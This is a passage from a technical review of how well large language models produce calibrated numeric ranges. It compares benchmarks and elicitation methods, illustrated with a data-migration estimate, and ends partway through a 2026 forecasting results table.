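GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini are old and fairly weak, but in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) tested eleven other models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked 400 questions about health, personality and jobs, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious, and requested an estimate with a 95% confidence interval for each. The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its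 settings. Epstein and colleagues found a smaller but still large shortfall on questions about rough magnitudes, where 99% ranges contained the answer 65% of the time.

Larger models did better. In Hobor and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 43% coverage, compared with 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning made the ranges wider relative to the estimates, but coverage did not change significantly, partly because the estimates were often too far off for modestly wider ranges to include the true values. On percentages from a US health survey, the median model estimate was 18%, while the median true value was 40%.

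The phrase "confidence interval" may also have made the ranges too narrow. A model could take it to mean the sampling error of a large survey, which might be one or two percentage points, rather than its own uncertainty about a figure it has never seen. Hobor and colleagues did not test other wordings. Asking for a low value with a 2.5% chance of being too high and a high value with a 2.5% chance of being too low would remove the ambiguity.

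Zou and Liu's more recent results are more mixed. They prompted models for a mean and a standard deviation for each effect, and the resulting 95% ranges contained between 10% and 100% of the true values, depending on the problem. So the same prompt can produce ranges that are much too narrow for one dataset and too wide for another.

### What a model's distribution is worth

Coverage shows whether a model's ranges contain the true value as often as they should, but not how much the model knows. OpenEstimate measures that knowledge by comparing the model's distribution with what someone could learn from a handful of real records.

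The benchmark has 178 statistics from three sources: 43 from job data on the website Glassdoor, 61 from PitchBook, a database of company funding, and 74 from NHANES, a US health survey. Nineteen are averages over a whole dataset, and the other 159 are averages over subgroups defined by one to three randomly chosen conditions. Renda and colleagues dropped subgroups with too few records. They also required each condition to shift the average by at least 5%, so that a model couldn't do well by always giving the overall average. Models may still have seen some of the 19 overall averages in training.

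Models chose a normal, lognormal or, for proportions, beta distribution and gave its parameters. As a baseline, Renda and colleagues drew five random records from the same subgroup and computed a distribution from those alone. They say the models' priors were about as informative as five records.

That summary combines datasets with very different results. The mean of the distribution from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, was closer to the truth than the five-record estimate for 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the funding statistics and 37% of the job statistics. Compared with the 30-record estimate, it was closer for 38%, 51% and 9%. The funding figure probably stays the same because a few companies raise enormous sums, so even 30 records give an unreliable average.

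The models compare less well with the baseline when the score covers the whole distribution. The table shows each model's CRPS divided by that of the five-record baseline, so values above 1 mean the baseline did better.

| Model | Funding (PitchBook) | Health (NHANES) | Jobs (Glassdoor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| o3-mini | 0.99 | 1.35 | 3.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.04 | 1.65 | 2.50 |
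| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.86 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.13 | 2.76 | 4.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.74 | 19.17 | 10.56 |

Only one of the 18 values is below 1. The very high ratios for the smallest Llama model come from its unit errors.

The models' spreads were generally too narrow for funding and health and too wide for jobs. For funding, even the best models' ranges had to extend about three standard deviations on each side of the mean to include 80% of the true values, whereas 1.3 would be enough for a calibrated bell curve. A wider distribution was a good sign of a larger error for health, but not a reliable one for funding or jobs.

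A weak prior can still help when combined with some data. Renda and colleagues updated o4-mini's distributions with five real records and compared the result with the five records alone. The combination was closer to the truth about 70% of the time in all three datasets. With 30 records, it was still closer 71% of the time for jobs and 82% for funding, but only 50% for health. A manager with records of three or four past migrations would probably do better to combine them with the model's distribution than to use either alone.

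Using o4-mini and GPT-4o, Renda and colleagues also compared three answer formats: a named distribution with its parameters, five quantiles, and a mean and standard deviation. They varied the temperature (which controls how random a model's word choices are) or the amount of reasoning, as well as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the question). None of these changes affected accuracy or calibration much.

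People, by contrast, did better in Soll and Klayman's experiment when they gave each bound separately. But Renda and colleagues didn't test that change. In all three formats, they told the model to reason at length and consider its uncertainty before answering, and they never asked for probabilities of fixed intervals. With 178 questions and two models, they could also have missed a small benefit. Until there is evidence that quantiles give better ranges, the best reason to prefer them is that they are easy to check and hard to misread.

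### Letting a fixed table set the spread

If a model's estimates are useful but its spreads are unreliable, a program could supply the spread instead. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for forecasts based on web searches. The usual approach gives the model all the evidence at once and asks for an answer. In LEAP, the model sees one piece of evidence at a time and reports only the value it points to and labels for how direct and how strong the evidence is. The program converts the labels into a standard deviation and combines the pieces.

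The table behind that conversion starts at 8% of the value for a direct measurement of the target, 18% for a related quantity and 45% for background information. It then multiplies this percentage by factors such as one for source quality. Suppose a vendor's website describes a similar migration that took 40 days. This is a related quantity, so it starts at 18%. Multiplying by 0.85 for a specific number, 0.95 for a second-tier source, 1.20 for weak strength, 1.15 for low reliability and 1.05 for a partial match to the question gives 21%, or 8.4 days.

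LEAP also needs a starting distribution. The program computes it from past values of the quantity if they exist, and otherwise asks the model for one without showing it any evidence. If the starting mean is μ₀ with standard deviation σ₀, and each piece of evidence has a value μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, the basic calculation is

1/σ² = 1/σ₀² + Σ 1/σᵢ²

μ = σ² × (μ₀/σ₀² + Σ μᵢ/σᵢ²).

More certain evidence gets more weight. If past migrations averaged 30 days with a standard deviation of 10, combining that with the vendor's figure of 40 days gives a mean of 36 days and a standard deviation of 6.4. The central 90% range is about 25 to 46 days.

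The program keeps only one item from each original source, so that five articles quoting the same report don't count five times. It reads each item repeatedly and gives it less weight if the readings differ. When the starting distribution comes from real data, the program discards any value more than four standard deviations from the starting mean, which catches many mistakes in units.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a forecast of the highest price of Apple's shares on 23 January 2026. Seven recent daily highs gave a starting mean of $250.74 and a standard deviation of $7.52. The program discarded an analyst's long-term price target of $190, which was eight standard deviations from the mean and wasn't a forecast for that date. The final forecast had a mean of $250.16 and a standard deviation of $5.70, which gives an 80% range of about $243 to $257. The true value was $249.41.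 When the same model was given all the evidence at once, it answered $249.00 with an 80% range of $245.50 to $253.50, a closer estimate with a narrower range. One case proves little, but it is odd to illustrate a method with an example where the simpler approach did better.

LEAP did better overall when Chen and colleagues tested both approaches with five models on 347 tasks, using the same evidence. They scored the numeric tasks with CRPS divided by the size of the true value and capped at 1, where lower is better. LEAP improved the score for every model, lowering it from 0.541 to 0.020 for GPT-5.4 mini but only from 0.259 to 0.258 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

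The numeric results come from only 52 of the 347 tasks, and Chen and colleagues don't report how often the ranges contained the true value. Dividing the score by the true value and capping it both make it improper, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean that the ranges reflect the model's uncertainty better. GPT-5.4 mini's average of 0.541 also means that many of its forecasts were off by more than half of the true value, so part of LEAP's gain may come from preventing large errors rather than from better spreads.

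The calibration results come from tasks where the model chose among options. On 60 tasks with GPT-5.4 mini, LEAP reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 9 percentage points, from 18 with the ordinary method. Some of the improvement came from the starting distribution, since giving it to the ordinary method cut the gap to 15 points. Without it, LEAP's gap was 21 points, worse than the ordinary method's. LEAP also used about twice as many tokens per task.

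One weakness of the formula is that each new piece of evidence narrows the range, even when the pieces disagree. Estimates of 20 and 60 days from two equally trusted sources give the same mean and spread as two estimates of 40 days, although the disagreement should make anyone less sure. The rule for discarding outliers can also remove accurate new information. If the migration's main supplier goes bankrupt, an estimate of 120 days may be right, but with a starting mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, the program would discard it.

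Instead of replacing the model's own spread with a fixed table, Zou and Liu kept the models' estimates and used a small dataset to set how far to trust them. In a test with randomly generated effects, where the estimates were bound to be wrong, using them did about a quarter as much harm with this spread as with the model's own. On three other problems with 20 data points each, where the estimates were good, the model's own spread gave predictions 0.5% to 2.5% more accurate than the spread set by the data.

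## Ranges from repeated answers and token probabilities

The manager can also get a range without asking the model for one, either by asking for a single number many times and seeing how much the answers vary, or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to each possible number. Neither method requires the model to put its uncertainty into words, which models do badly. But both work only if the spread of the model's possible answers matches how wrong those answers tend to be.

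### Sampling many answers

To get a sampled range, the manager writes a prompt that asks for one number in a fixed unit and sends it many times, each time in a new conversation so that no reply depends on an earlier one. Suppose 19 replies about the migration, sorted, are 18, 20, 20, 21, 22, 24, 25, 25, 25, 25, 26, 28, 28, 30, 30, 30, 32, 35 and 45 days.

A twentieth reply is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the sorted list, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the lowest and the same chance of being the highest. The range from 18 to 45 days is therefore a 90% range for the next reply. By the same argument, a 99% range requires at least 199 replies. With more than 19 replies, the manager can base the 90% range on the 5% and 95% quantiles, which depend less on a single odd answer.

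This needs access only to the model's text, with some randomness in its word choices. The main cost is paying for every reply.

The sampled range is for the model's next reply, but the manager wants a range for the migration. If the model gives its best single estimate every time, the sampled range can have no width, however uncertain the migration is.

Models are bad at producing random outcomes, so asking for one possible outcome instead of a best estimate may not help as much as it should in theory. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that chat models keep giving the same output, and that changing the temperature or the prompt doesn't fix this. The same models could describe the distribution accurately in one reply. When the goal was to match human survey answers, asking for this description instead more than halved the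 error. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) finds that models' samples can differ substantially from a target distribution even when the prompt includes it.

### Why replies can agree and still be wrong

Repeated answers can also share an error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this with 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 estimation questions. They expressed each error in powers of ten and split it into three parts:

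error of reply *k* to question *j* = μ + *c*ⱼ + *u*ⱼₖ.

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, *c*ⱼ is the extra error that all its replies to question *j* share, and *u*ⱼₖ is the part that differs between replies. A sampled range reflects only *u*. For the median model, the shared part *c* made up 91% of the variance in errors across questions.

If both parts follow bell curves, μ is zero and replies vary equally on every question, a 90% range for the next reply would contain the truth only about 40% of the time. On most questions the replies varied even less than this calculation assumes. The middle half of a group of five replies typically spanned a factor of 1.6, while half of all answers were wrong by a factor of more than 70.

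Averaging replies doesn't remove an error they share either. Combining 30 replies reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, but would have reduced it by 74% to 79% if the replies had been unbiased on each question.

To make the replies differ more, Fortuna and Bertalanič also raised the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 in four models. This increased the spread more than fourfold but changed the error of a group of ten by about 1% at most, so the temperature can set the width of a sampled range with almost no effect on its centre. Epstein and colleagues suggest testing several temperatures on questions with known answers and keeping the one that gives the best ranges. They did not try it because so many samples would have been expensive.

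Sampling from several models seems more promising than sampling repeatedly from one. The errors of two replies to the same question had a correlation of 0.91 when the replies came from one model and 0.59 when they came from different models, so the spread of a mixed group's answers reflects more of the error. It still misses some, because all 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. The models should also answer independently. When copies of one model read each other's replies and revised their own, the spread fell by 93% but the shared error stayed the same.

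These models were fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and ran with their reasoning modes off. One of the prompts also asked for the number before the explanation, so the explanation couldn't affect it. Letting models reason first may not make their answers vary more. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that reasoning made wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, and asked each question eight times. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the smaller model matched was 38% without reasoning and 51% with it. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, although it also reduced the number of errors. These questions had exact answers, but a model that keeps repeating the same wrong duration would also produce a narrow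 range around the wrong value.

Bigger models may not solve this. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that errors that vary between samples become much rarer as models grow, while errors that stay the same do not. If so, sampling would miss a growing share of the remaining errors. Agreement between samples can still help identify the more reliable answers, as Xiong and colleagues found, but a calibrated range also needs the samples' spread to be as large as the typical error.

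### Building a distribution from digits

The model's token probabilities show what it could have answered, so there is no need to draw many samples. Suppose the prompt asks for only a whole number of days, and the model writes one digit per token. The probability of 25 is the probability that the first digit is 2, multiplied by the probability that the next is 5 given that the first is 2. The table shows this calculation for every answer in a made-up example.

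| First digit | Second digit | Answer | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (60%) | 0 (20%) | 20 days | 12% | 12% |
| 2 (60%) | 5 (70%) | 25 days | 42% | 54% |
| 2 (60%) | 8 (10%) | 28 days | 6% | 60% |
| 3 (30%) | 0 (80%) | 30 days | 24% | 84% |
| 3 (30%) | 5 (20%) | 35 days | 6% | 90% |
| 4 (10%) | 0 (60%) | 40 days | 6% | 96% |
| 4 (10%) | 5 (40%) | 45 days | 4% | 100% |

The running total passes 5% at 20 days and 95% at 40 days, so the central 90% range is 20 to 40 days.

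A number that starts with 2 could be 2 or 250, so the calculation must include the probability that the number ends after each digit. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) counts a one-digit answer only if the next token ends the reply. In *LLM Processes*, Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024) put an end marker after every number in the prompt, so that the model learned to write one too.

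Access is a bigger obstacle, because many providers reveal no token probabilities or only those of the few most likely tokens. *Prompt framing* used the top five tokens and set aside cases where the valid answers among them had a total probability below 90%. A range needs a stricter check, because the missing probability may lie in the tails, where the range's bounds are. Visible answers with a total probability of 95% aren't enough to set a 99% range. The manager also needs the second-digit probabilities for every first digit, including those the model didn't pick. Getting them requires an open model or a service that lets users write the start of the reply.

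Token probabilities can also understate a model's uncertainty when it reasons before answering. Once the model has written "so the total comes to about 25 days", it will put nearly all its probability on 25. That probability shows how sure the model is of its number given that chain of reasoning, and a different chain might have led to 35. Averaging over many chains would fix this, but it requires repeated sampling. Token probabilities are therefore most useful when the model answers immediately, which may make its estimate worse.

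With an open model, it is also possible to estimate a range without generating any numbers. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, trained a small network to predict the quantiles of Llama-2-7B's answers from the model's internal activations. The model's task was to continue a series of numbers. For estimating the next number, the method was about as accurate as averaging 20 to 25 samples. On artificial series, the predicted 90% ranges contained about 91% of the model's own samples. But when the network was trained only on artificial series, its 90% ranges contained just 68% of the model's samples on real ones. These percentages measure how well the network imitates sampling, and its ranges inherit any error that the samples share.

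### Are the probabilities any good?

One way to check token probabilities is to ask about events with known chances. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, gave models sentences such as one about a boy who reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The probability of "red" as the next word should be about 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

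All 12 chat models did worse than a crude rule that gives 70% to whichever option has the higher count, even though Lovering and colleagues told them to match their probabilities to the numbers. Without that instruction, naming the likelier colour could have been a reasonable response to what looked like a request for a best guess. Irrelevant details also affected the answers. GPT-4o mini often favoured the option that came first in the sentence, and Llama-3.1-8B often favoured the one that came second.

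Their test with whole numbers is closer to a range. The sentence described someone picking a number at random from a short interval, so every number in it should have been equally likely. On average, the correct probabilities were about as spread out as a choice among five equally likely numbers, while GPT-4o's were about as spread out as a choice among two or three. In the eight open models, the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant accounted for much of the narrowing.

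These results show that chat models can concentrate their probabilities far too much even when the prompt contains all the information needed to calculate them correctly. They don't directly measure the quality of ranges, because not knowing how long a migration will take is different from not knowing which marble someone drew.

### FermiEval

Epstein and colleagues compared token probabilities with stated ranges on real estimation questions. Their benchmark, FermiEval, appeared in October 2025 and draws on the Science Olympiad, a US school competition. It has 1,000 questions that ask for a rough magnitude. They adjusted their methods on 500 of these and set aside the other 500 for testing. A model gives its range as two whole-number exponents of 10, so 3 to 5 means 1,000 to 100,000.

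GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, all from 2024 or 2025, were asked for ranges at 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8% confidence. Coverage hardly rose with the confidence level, and the 99% ranges contained the true value only about 65% of the time.

Epstein and colleagues could use the other method only with GPT-4o mini, whose provider revealed enough token probabilities (the top 20). They asked the model for a single exponent, sorted the candidates from most to least likely, and included them one by one until their total probability passed the requested level. The range ran from the lowest exponent included to the highest. For example, if the model gives 50% to 6, 25% to 7, 12% to 5, 8% to 8 and 5% to 9, a 90% range includes the first four and runs from 10⁵ to 10⁸.

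The table compares the methods for GPT-4o mini. The last column shows stated ranges after conformal prediction, which adjusts ranges using the errors on past questions. The interval scores are in powers of ten, and lower is better.

| Level | Coverage, stated | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, stated | Score, token probabilities | Score, stated and adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
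| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

Token probabilities brought coverage much closer to the requested level, but the interval score got 19% worse at the 90% level because the penalty for extra width outweighed the benefit of fewer misses. The score improved by 5% at 95% and by 20% at 99%, where misses are penalised more heavily. One likely reason for the worse score at 90% is that a single odd candidate stretches the whole range. If the model puts a little probability on an exponent of 15 as well as on 5 to 8, including 15 makes the range run from 10⁵ to 10¹⁵. Picking the most likely values also gives a range closer to the shortest one than to the central one, and the interval score favours central ranges.

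Adjusting the stated ranges gave the best score at every level. At the 99% level, it lowered the score by 54% for GPT-4o mini, 62% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 61% for the Grok model.

Epstein and colleagues recommend token probabilities when no past outcomes are available. However, their method flattens the probabilities by an amount chosen on the 500 training questions, and they do not make clear whether the coverage figures include this step. If the figures do, a manager without past outcomes should expect less improvement.

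When the stated 99% ranges missed, they missed by about three powers of ten on average. Each power of ten by which a range misses adds 200 to its score, and the average score was 237.6 with 36% of ranges missing. A few very bad answers or errors in the answer key could account for much of the average miss. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the answers in their own main question set as possibly wrong. If that many answers are wrong, even a perfect forecaster's 99% ranges could fall well short of 99% coverage.

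### The perception-tunnel hypothesis

Coverage stays near 65% whatever level the prompt requests. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model has a reasonable distribution for the answer but draws on only part of it in each reply, and treats that part as the whole.

The slice contains a share β of the probability in the full distribution *F*. It starts at a random quantile level *I*, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 − β. If β is 0.6 and *I* is 0.1, the slice runs from the 10% quantile of *F* to the 70% quantile. A 90% range leaves out 5% of the slice at each end, which is 3% of *F*. The model's bounds are therefore the 13% and 67% quantiles of *F*, and its "90%" range contains 54% of the probability.

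If this is right, a simple correction is to ask for the same range many times, then take the α/2 quantile of the lower bounds and the 1 − α/2 quantile of the upper bounds. For 90% ranges, these are the 5% and 95% quantiles.

The proof is short. Let *L* be the lower bound in one reply. It cuts off a share α/2 of the slice, so its position in the full distribution is

*F*(*L*) = *I* + αβ/2.

Since *I* is uniform between 0 and 1 − β, *F*(*L*) is uniform between αβ/2 and 1 − β + αβ/2. The α/2 quantile of a uniform distribution lies a fraction α/2 of the way along it, which here is

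αβ/2 + (α/2)(1 − β) = α/2.

So the α/2 quantile of the lower bounds is the α/2 quantile of *F*. For the upper bound *U*, *F*(*U*) = *I* + (1 − α/2)β, and the same steps show that the 1 − α/2 quantile of the upper bounds is the 1 − α/2 quantile of *F*. The width β cancels out, so its value isn't needed.

Epstein and colleagues did not test this recipe on real replies, and the proof depends on several untested assumptions. The slices must be equally likely to start anywhere in the allowed interval. If they cluster around the middle, the corrected range will still be too narrow. The model must also compute the quantiles of its slice correctly, and each reply must use a fresh slice of the same size. Most importantly, the recipe recovers the model's own distribution *F*, which could be wrong. If every reply shares the same error, the corrected range will share it too.

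The coverage figures fit the hypothesis but are only weak evidence for it. If *F* is calibrated, a single range should contain the truth with probability β(1 − α). With β at 0.65, that gives 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels in the table, close to the observed 63%, 59% and 64%. But a model whose ranges didn't depend on the requested level would produce much the same pattern.

The two explanations are easier to tell apart at lower confidence levels. With β at 0.65, coverage should fall to 39% when the prompt asks for 60% ranges. But on Bahaj and colleagues' medical questions, GPT-4o mini's coverage was the same whether the prompt asked for 60% or 95% ranges. Their prompt had flaws, but this result favours the simpler explanation that the model mostly ignores the requested level.

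The recipe might still help because, with about 20 replies, its bounds are close to the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound. Bahaj and colleagues raised coverage by merging ranges using those two extremes.

### Ranges for a whole curve

Some questions need many related numbers, such as how many records the migration will move in each of the next ten weeks. *LLM Processes* was an early method for this. Requeima and colleagues wrote the known points into the prompt as text, described details such as the place and the quantity, and asked a model for the value at each new point. They usually took 50 samples per point and reported the median and a 95% range. They could also build the distribution from the probabilities the model gave each digit.

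They compared two ways of predicting several points. In the independent version, the model predicts each week without its predictions for the other weeks in the prompt. The resulting weekly ranges aren't enough to work out a range for the ten-week total, because a slow first week may make a slow second week more likely. In the autoregressive version, the model samples a value for week one, adds it to the prompt, then predicts week two, and so on. Each run produces values for all ten weeks, so the manager can add up each run and take quantiles of the totals. This version gave better predictions in their tests, although the results depend on the order in which the model predicts the points.

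*LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression* (Biggs and Willis, 2026) found that some paths had drifted far from the data after 96 points, and most had after 256. The model uses its own earlier mistakes as data, so the errors build up. Predicting each point independently avoids this, but the ranges can be too wide.

Their method multiplies the probability distribution from the independent predictions by that of a much smaller model trained on artificial examples of smooth and repeating curves. A path therefore scores well only if it is plausible under both models. The table shows the CRPS (lower is better) on three curves, with Qwen-3.6-27B as the language model.

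| Curve | Independent | Autoregressive | Small model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines with a sudden jump | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Repeating pattern with a trend | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, Hawaii | 0.62 | 1.52 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The combination did best on two of the curves. The prompt described the shape of the curve with a jump, and the autoregressive version followed that shape almost perfectly. Three curves are not much evidence, and the margin over independent predictions on the Mauna Loa data is well within the uncertainty that Biggs and Willis report. They also give no coverage figures. Multiplying the distributions treats the two models as independent sources of evidence, so if both make the same mistake, the combined range can become narrower around that mistake.

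## How well ranges for future quantities hold up

Most of the tests so far used questions about facts people could already look up or calculate, but the manager wants a range for a migration that hasn't happened yet. QuantSightBench (Qin and Andriushchenko, April 2026) tests ranges for future numbers taken from the news.

Eleven models answered 1,000 questions with resolution dates between September 2025 and January 2026, giving a median and a 90% range for each. In the first of three settings, they saw only the question. In the second, they also saw some background text. In the third, they could search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025 without limit before answering. The search prompt included instructions to ignore irrelevant articles and to give wide ranges if the models found nothing useful.

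The table shows coverage with search for eight of the models.

| Model | Coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

None of the 11 models reached 90%. The standard error with 1,000 questions is between 1 and 2 points, so chance can't explain even Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11-point shortfall, though it could explain that model's lead over Grok 4. Qin and Andriushchenko report that newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, but GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.1 by only 0.7 points and had a worse interval score.

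These results are from spring 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the table. All eight models had higher coverage than the 40% to 60% typical of people's 90% ranges in experiments. But those people answered different questions, and nobody has published human answers to the questions used here.

The interval scores were also poor. Opus 4.6 averaged 7.0 on the log version of the score, the same as a forecaster whose ranges always contained the truth but whose upper bounds were all about 1,100 times the lower bounds. A few enormous errors may account for much of the score. If 2% of the answers missed by a factor of a thousand because of unit mistakes, they would contribute about 2.8 of the 7 points.

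### Large numbers

Coverage was above 80% for most models when the true value was between 1 and 10. When the true value was over 100,000, coverage was below 65% for most models and below 50% for several. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble judging scale.

Part of this pattern comes from grouping questions by their true values, which lowers the coverage of even a calibrated model among the largest outcomes. The groups also depend on the units the question writer chose. The $300 billion climate finance goal counts as 300, while a town's population of 150,000 counts as a large number. Numbers with many digits leave more room for unit errors, such as answering 150 instead of 150,000. Gemini 3 Pro had an average log score of 23.7 on the largest numbers, and such errors in one answer out of ten would explain more than half of that.

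Qin and Andriushchenko also checked whether models gave wider ranges when their estimates were further off. They divided both the width of the range and the error of its midpoint by the true value, and found that the two rose together for every model. But dividing by the true value can produce this pattern even when a model never adjusts its widths. Suppose a model always answers "20 to 30 days". If the truth is 5 days, the relative width is 2 and the relative error is 4. If the truth is 50 days, they are 0.2 and 0.5. Dividing by the model's own median would have avoided this.

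### What raised coverage

Qin and Andriushchenko found that stating the confidence level in the prompt improved the ranges from both models they tested this on. GPT-5.4's ranges contained the truth 68.2% of the time when the search prompt gave no level and 75.3% when it asked for 90%. For Opus 4.6, the share rose from 67.0% to 73.6%. The log interval score also improved, from 11.4 to 7.3 for GPT-5.4 and from 10.7 to 7.0 for Opus 4.6.

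The ranges without a stated probability would have been about right as 67% ranges. They weren't necessarily miscalibrated, since they had no target coverage, but a reader may take them to be more reliable than that. For example, GPT-5.1's answer to a question about Montreal's population in 2027 included an unrequested "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million, with no stated probability.

GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also gave wider ranges when asked for a higher confidence level, unlike the older models that Bahaj and colleagues tested, but the ranges still weren't wide enough. At 80%, 90% and 95%, all three models' ranges contained the true value less often than they should have, and the shortfall grew with the level.

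More reasoning had mixed effects. The table shows coverage at three reasoning-length settings, with the log interval score in brackets (lower is better). The model had background text but no search.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% (7.4) | 78.4% (7.0) | 76.0% (7.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% (7.5) | 69.7% (7.1) | 72.6% (6.7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% (8.4) | 71.4% (8.1) | 72.7% (7.8) |
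| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% (8.6) | not available | 65.0% (8.3) |

Only Opus 4.5's seven-point gain is clearly larger than chance would produce. Its interval score also improved, so the extra coverage was worth the wider ranges. For GPT-5.1, the differences are small enough to be noise.

Background text generally improved both coverage and the interval score. This is a little surprising, because the backgrounds in the paper's three sample questions are each one sentence long and contain no figures. For example, the background for a question about silver explains that the market is in deficit when demand exceeds supply. Perhaps such text helps by clarifying what the question is about.

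### Why more searches go with worse coverage

When models could search, their coverage was about 86% on questions where they used one round of searching and 65% where they used five. The questions with five rounds were probably harder, since models tend to keep searching when they haven't found a clear answer, so the lower coverage doesn't mean the extra searches made the ranges worse.

The figures also combine results from all the models. If the weaker models searched more often, coverage would fall as the number of rounds rose, even if question difficulty had no effect. A proper test would have each model answer the same questions several times, each time with a randomly chosen limit on searches.

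Comparing the settings gives better evidence, because the questions are the same with and without search. Qin and Andriushchenko report that search helped open models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 the most. But coverage was lower with search than with background text alone for GPT-5.1 (74.6% versus 76% to 78%) and Sonnet 4.5 (68.0% versus 70% to 73%). These gaps are small, and the reasoning effort may have differed between the two tests. Still, search can plausibly make a range too narrow, because the model may build the range around a specific figure in an article, even if that figure is out of date or measures something slightly different.

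### Questions that already had answers

The recorded answers to all three sample questions in the paper seem to have been in print before September 2025. One question is about the climate finance goal from November 2024. Another asks how many deaths officials would have confirmed by October 2025 in the June 2025 crash of Air India Flight 171. The recorded answer, 260, was in the news by July 2025.

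The last sample question is about the silver market's supply deficit in 2025. The recorded answer, 117.6 million ounces, matches a forecast that the Silver Institute, an industry association, published in April 2025. If the answer came from that forecast, a model that correctly predicted a different final figure would be marked wrong.

Qin and Andriushchenko tried to filter out questions that a model could answer by recalling a fact, but we can't tell from three examples how many remained. Even a moderate number would change what the coverage figures mean. Suppose a fifth of the questions had settled answers. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained 95% of those answers, its overall coverage of 79.1% would imply 75% coverage on the real forecasts. If its ranges contained only 60% of them, the implied coverage would be 84%.

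The low figure for settled questions is plausible. The Air India crash killed 260 people, 241 on the plane and 19 on the ground. A model that recalls only the 241 and answers "240 to 245" would miss the total, although it wasn't forecasting anything. The 79.1% therefore reflects a mix of looking things up, interpreting questions and predicting the future, and it may not apply to a migration whose duration no article reports.

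A smaller issue is that GPT-5.4's published coverage of 75.33% is impossible if each of 1,000 questions counts once. Either some answers are missing or the figure averages several runs. If answers are missing, the published coverage could be too high or too low, depending on which ones.

None of this makes it likely that the models were well calibrated. Errors in the questions or answers would have to explain about half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's misses to bring it up to 90%, and more than half of every other model's. But they could easily explain a few percentage points of the shortfall.

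### Comparison with OpenEstimate

OpenEstimate, the benchmark built from unpublished statistics, found that changing the prompt or the settings made little difference. QuantSightBench found gains of around seven points from stating the level and, for one model, from more reasoning.

The two tests mostly changed different things. Renda and colleagues compared answer formats, system prompts and either temperature or reasoning effort, while Qin and Andriushchenko changed the information available and whether the prompt stated how likely the range should be to contain the true value. Stating that probability is a bigger change than asking for the same distribution in another format.

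Reasoning effort is the only setting that both OpenEstimate and QuantSightBench varied. OpenEstimate might have missed an effect the size of Opus 4.5's because it has only 178 questions. If the answers under two settings were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points with 178 questions, compared with 2 points with 1,000. The effect also depends on the model, and three of the four models in QuantSightBench showed little or none. OpenEstimate varied effort only for o4-mini, which may be another model that doesn't benefit.

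Whether longer reasoning helps may also depend on the kind of question. It can help a model recall a relevant news report or notice that a question asks for a total, but the model has less information to draw on when asked for the average weight of a group that nobody has studied. Longer reasoning may therefore help the manager if the model knows about similar migrations, but may not if the main uncertainty is how messy the firm's own records are.

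### Newer models

FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, ran newer models on its benchmark BTF-3 between June and August 2026 and published the results. The benchmark has 371 numeric and 2,015 yes-or-no questions. Models answered as if it were late April or May 2026, using a frozen copy of the web, and the outcomes became known over the following months.

The numeric score is a normalised ranked probability score, a relative of the CRPS, and lower is better.

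| Model | Numeric score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.128 | 0.118–0.140 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.130 | 0.120–0.142 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.134 | 0.122–0.146 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.135 | 0.124–0.146 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.146 | 0.135–0.158 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.150 | 0.138–0.162 |
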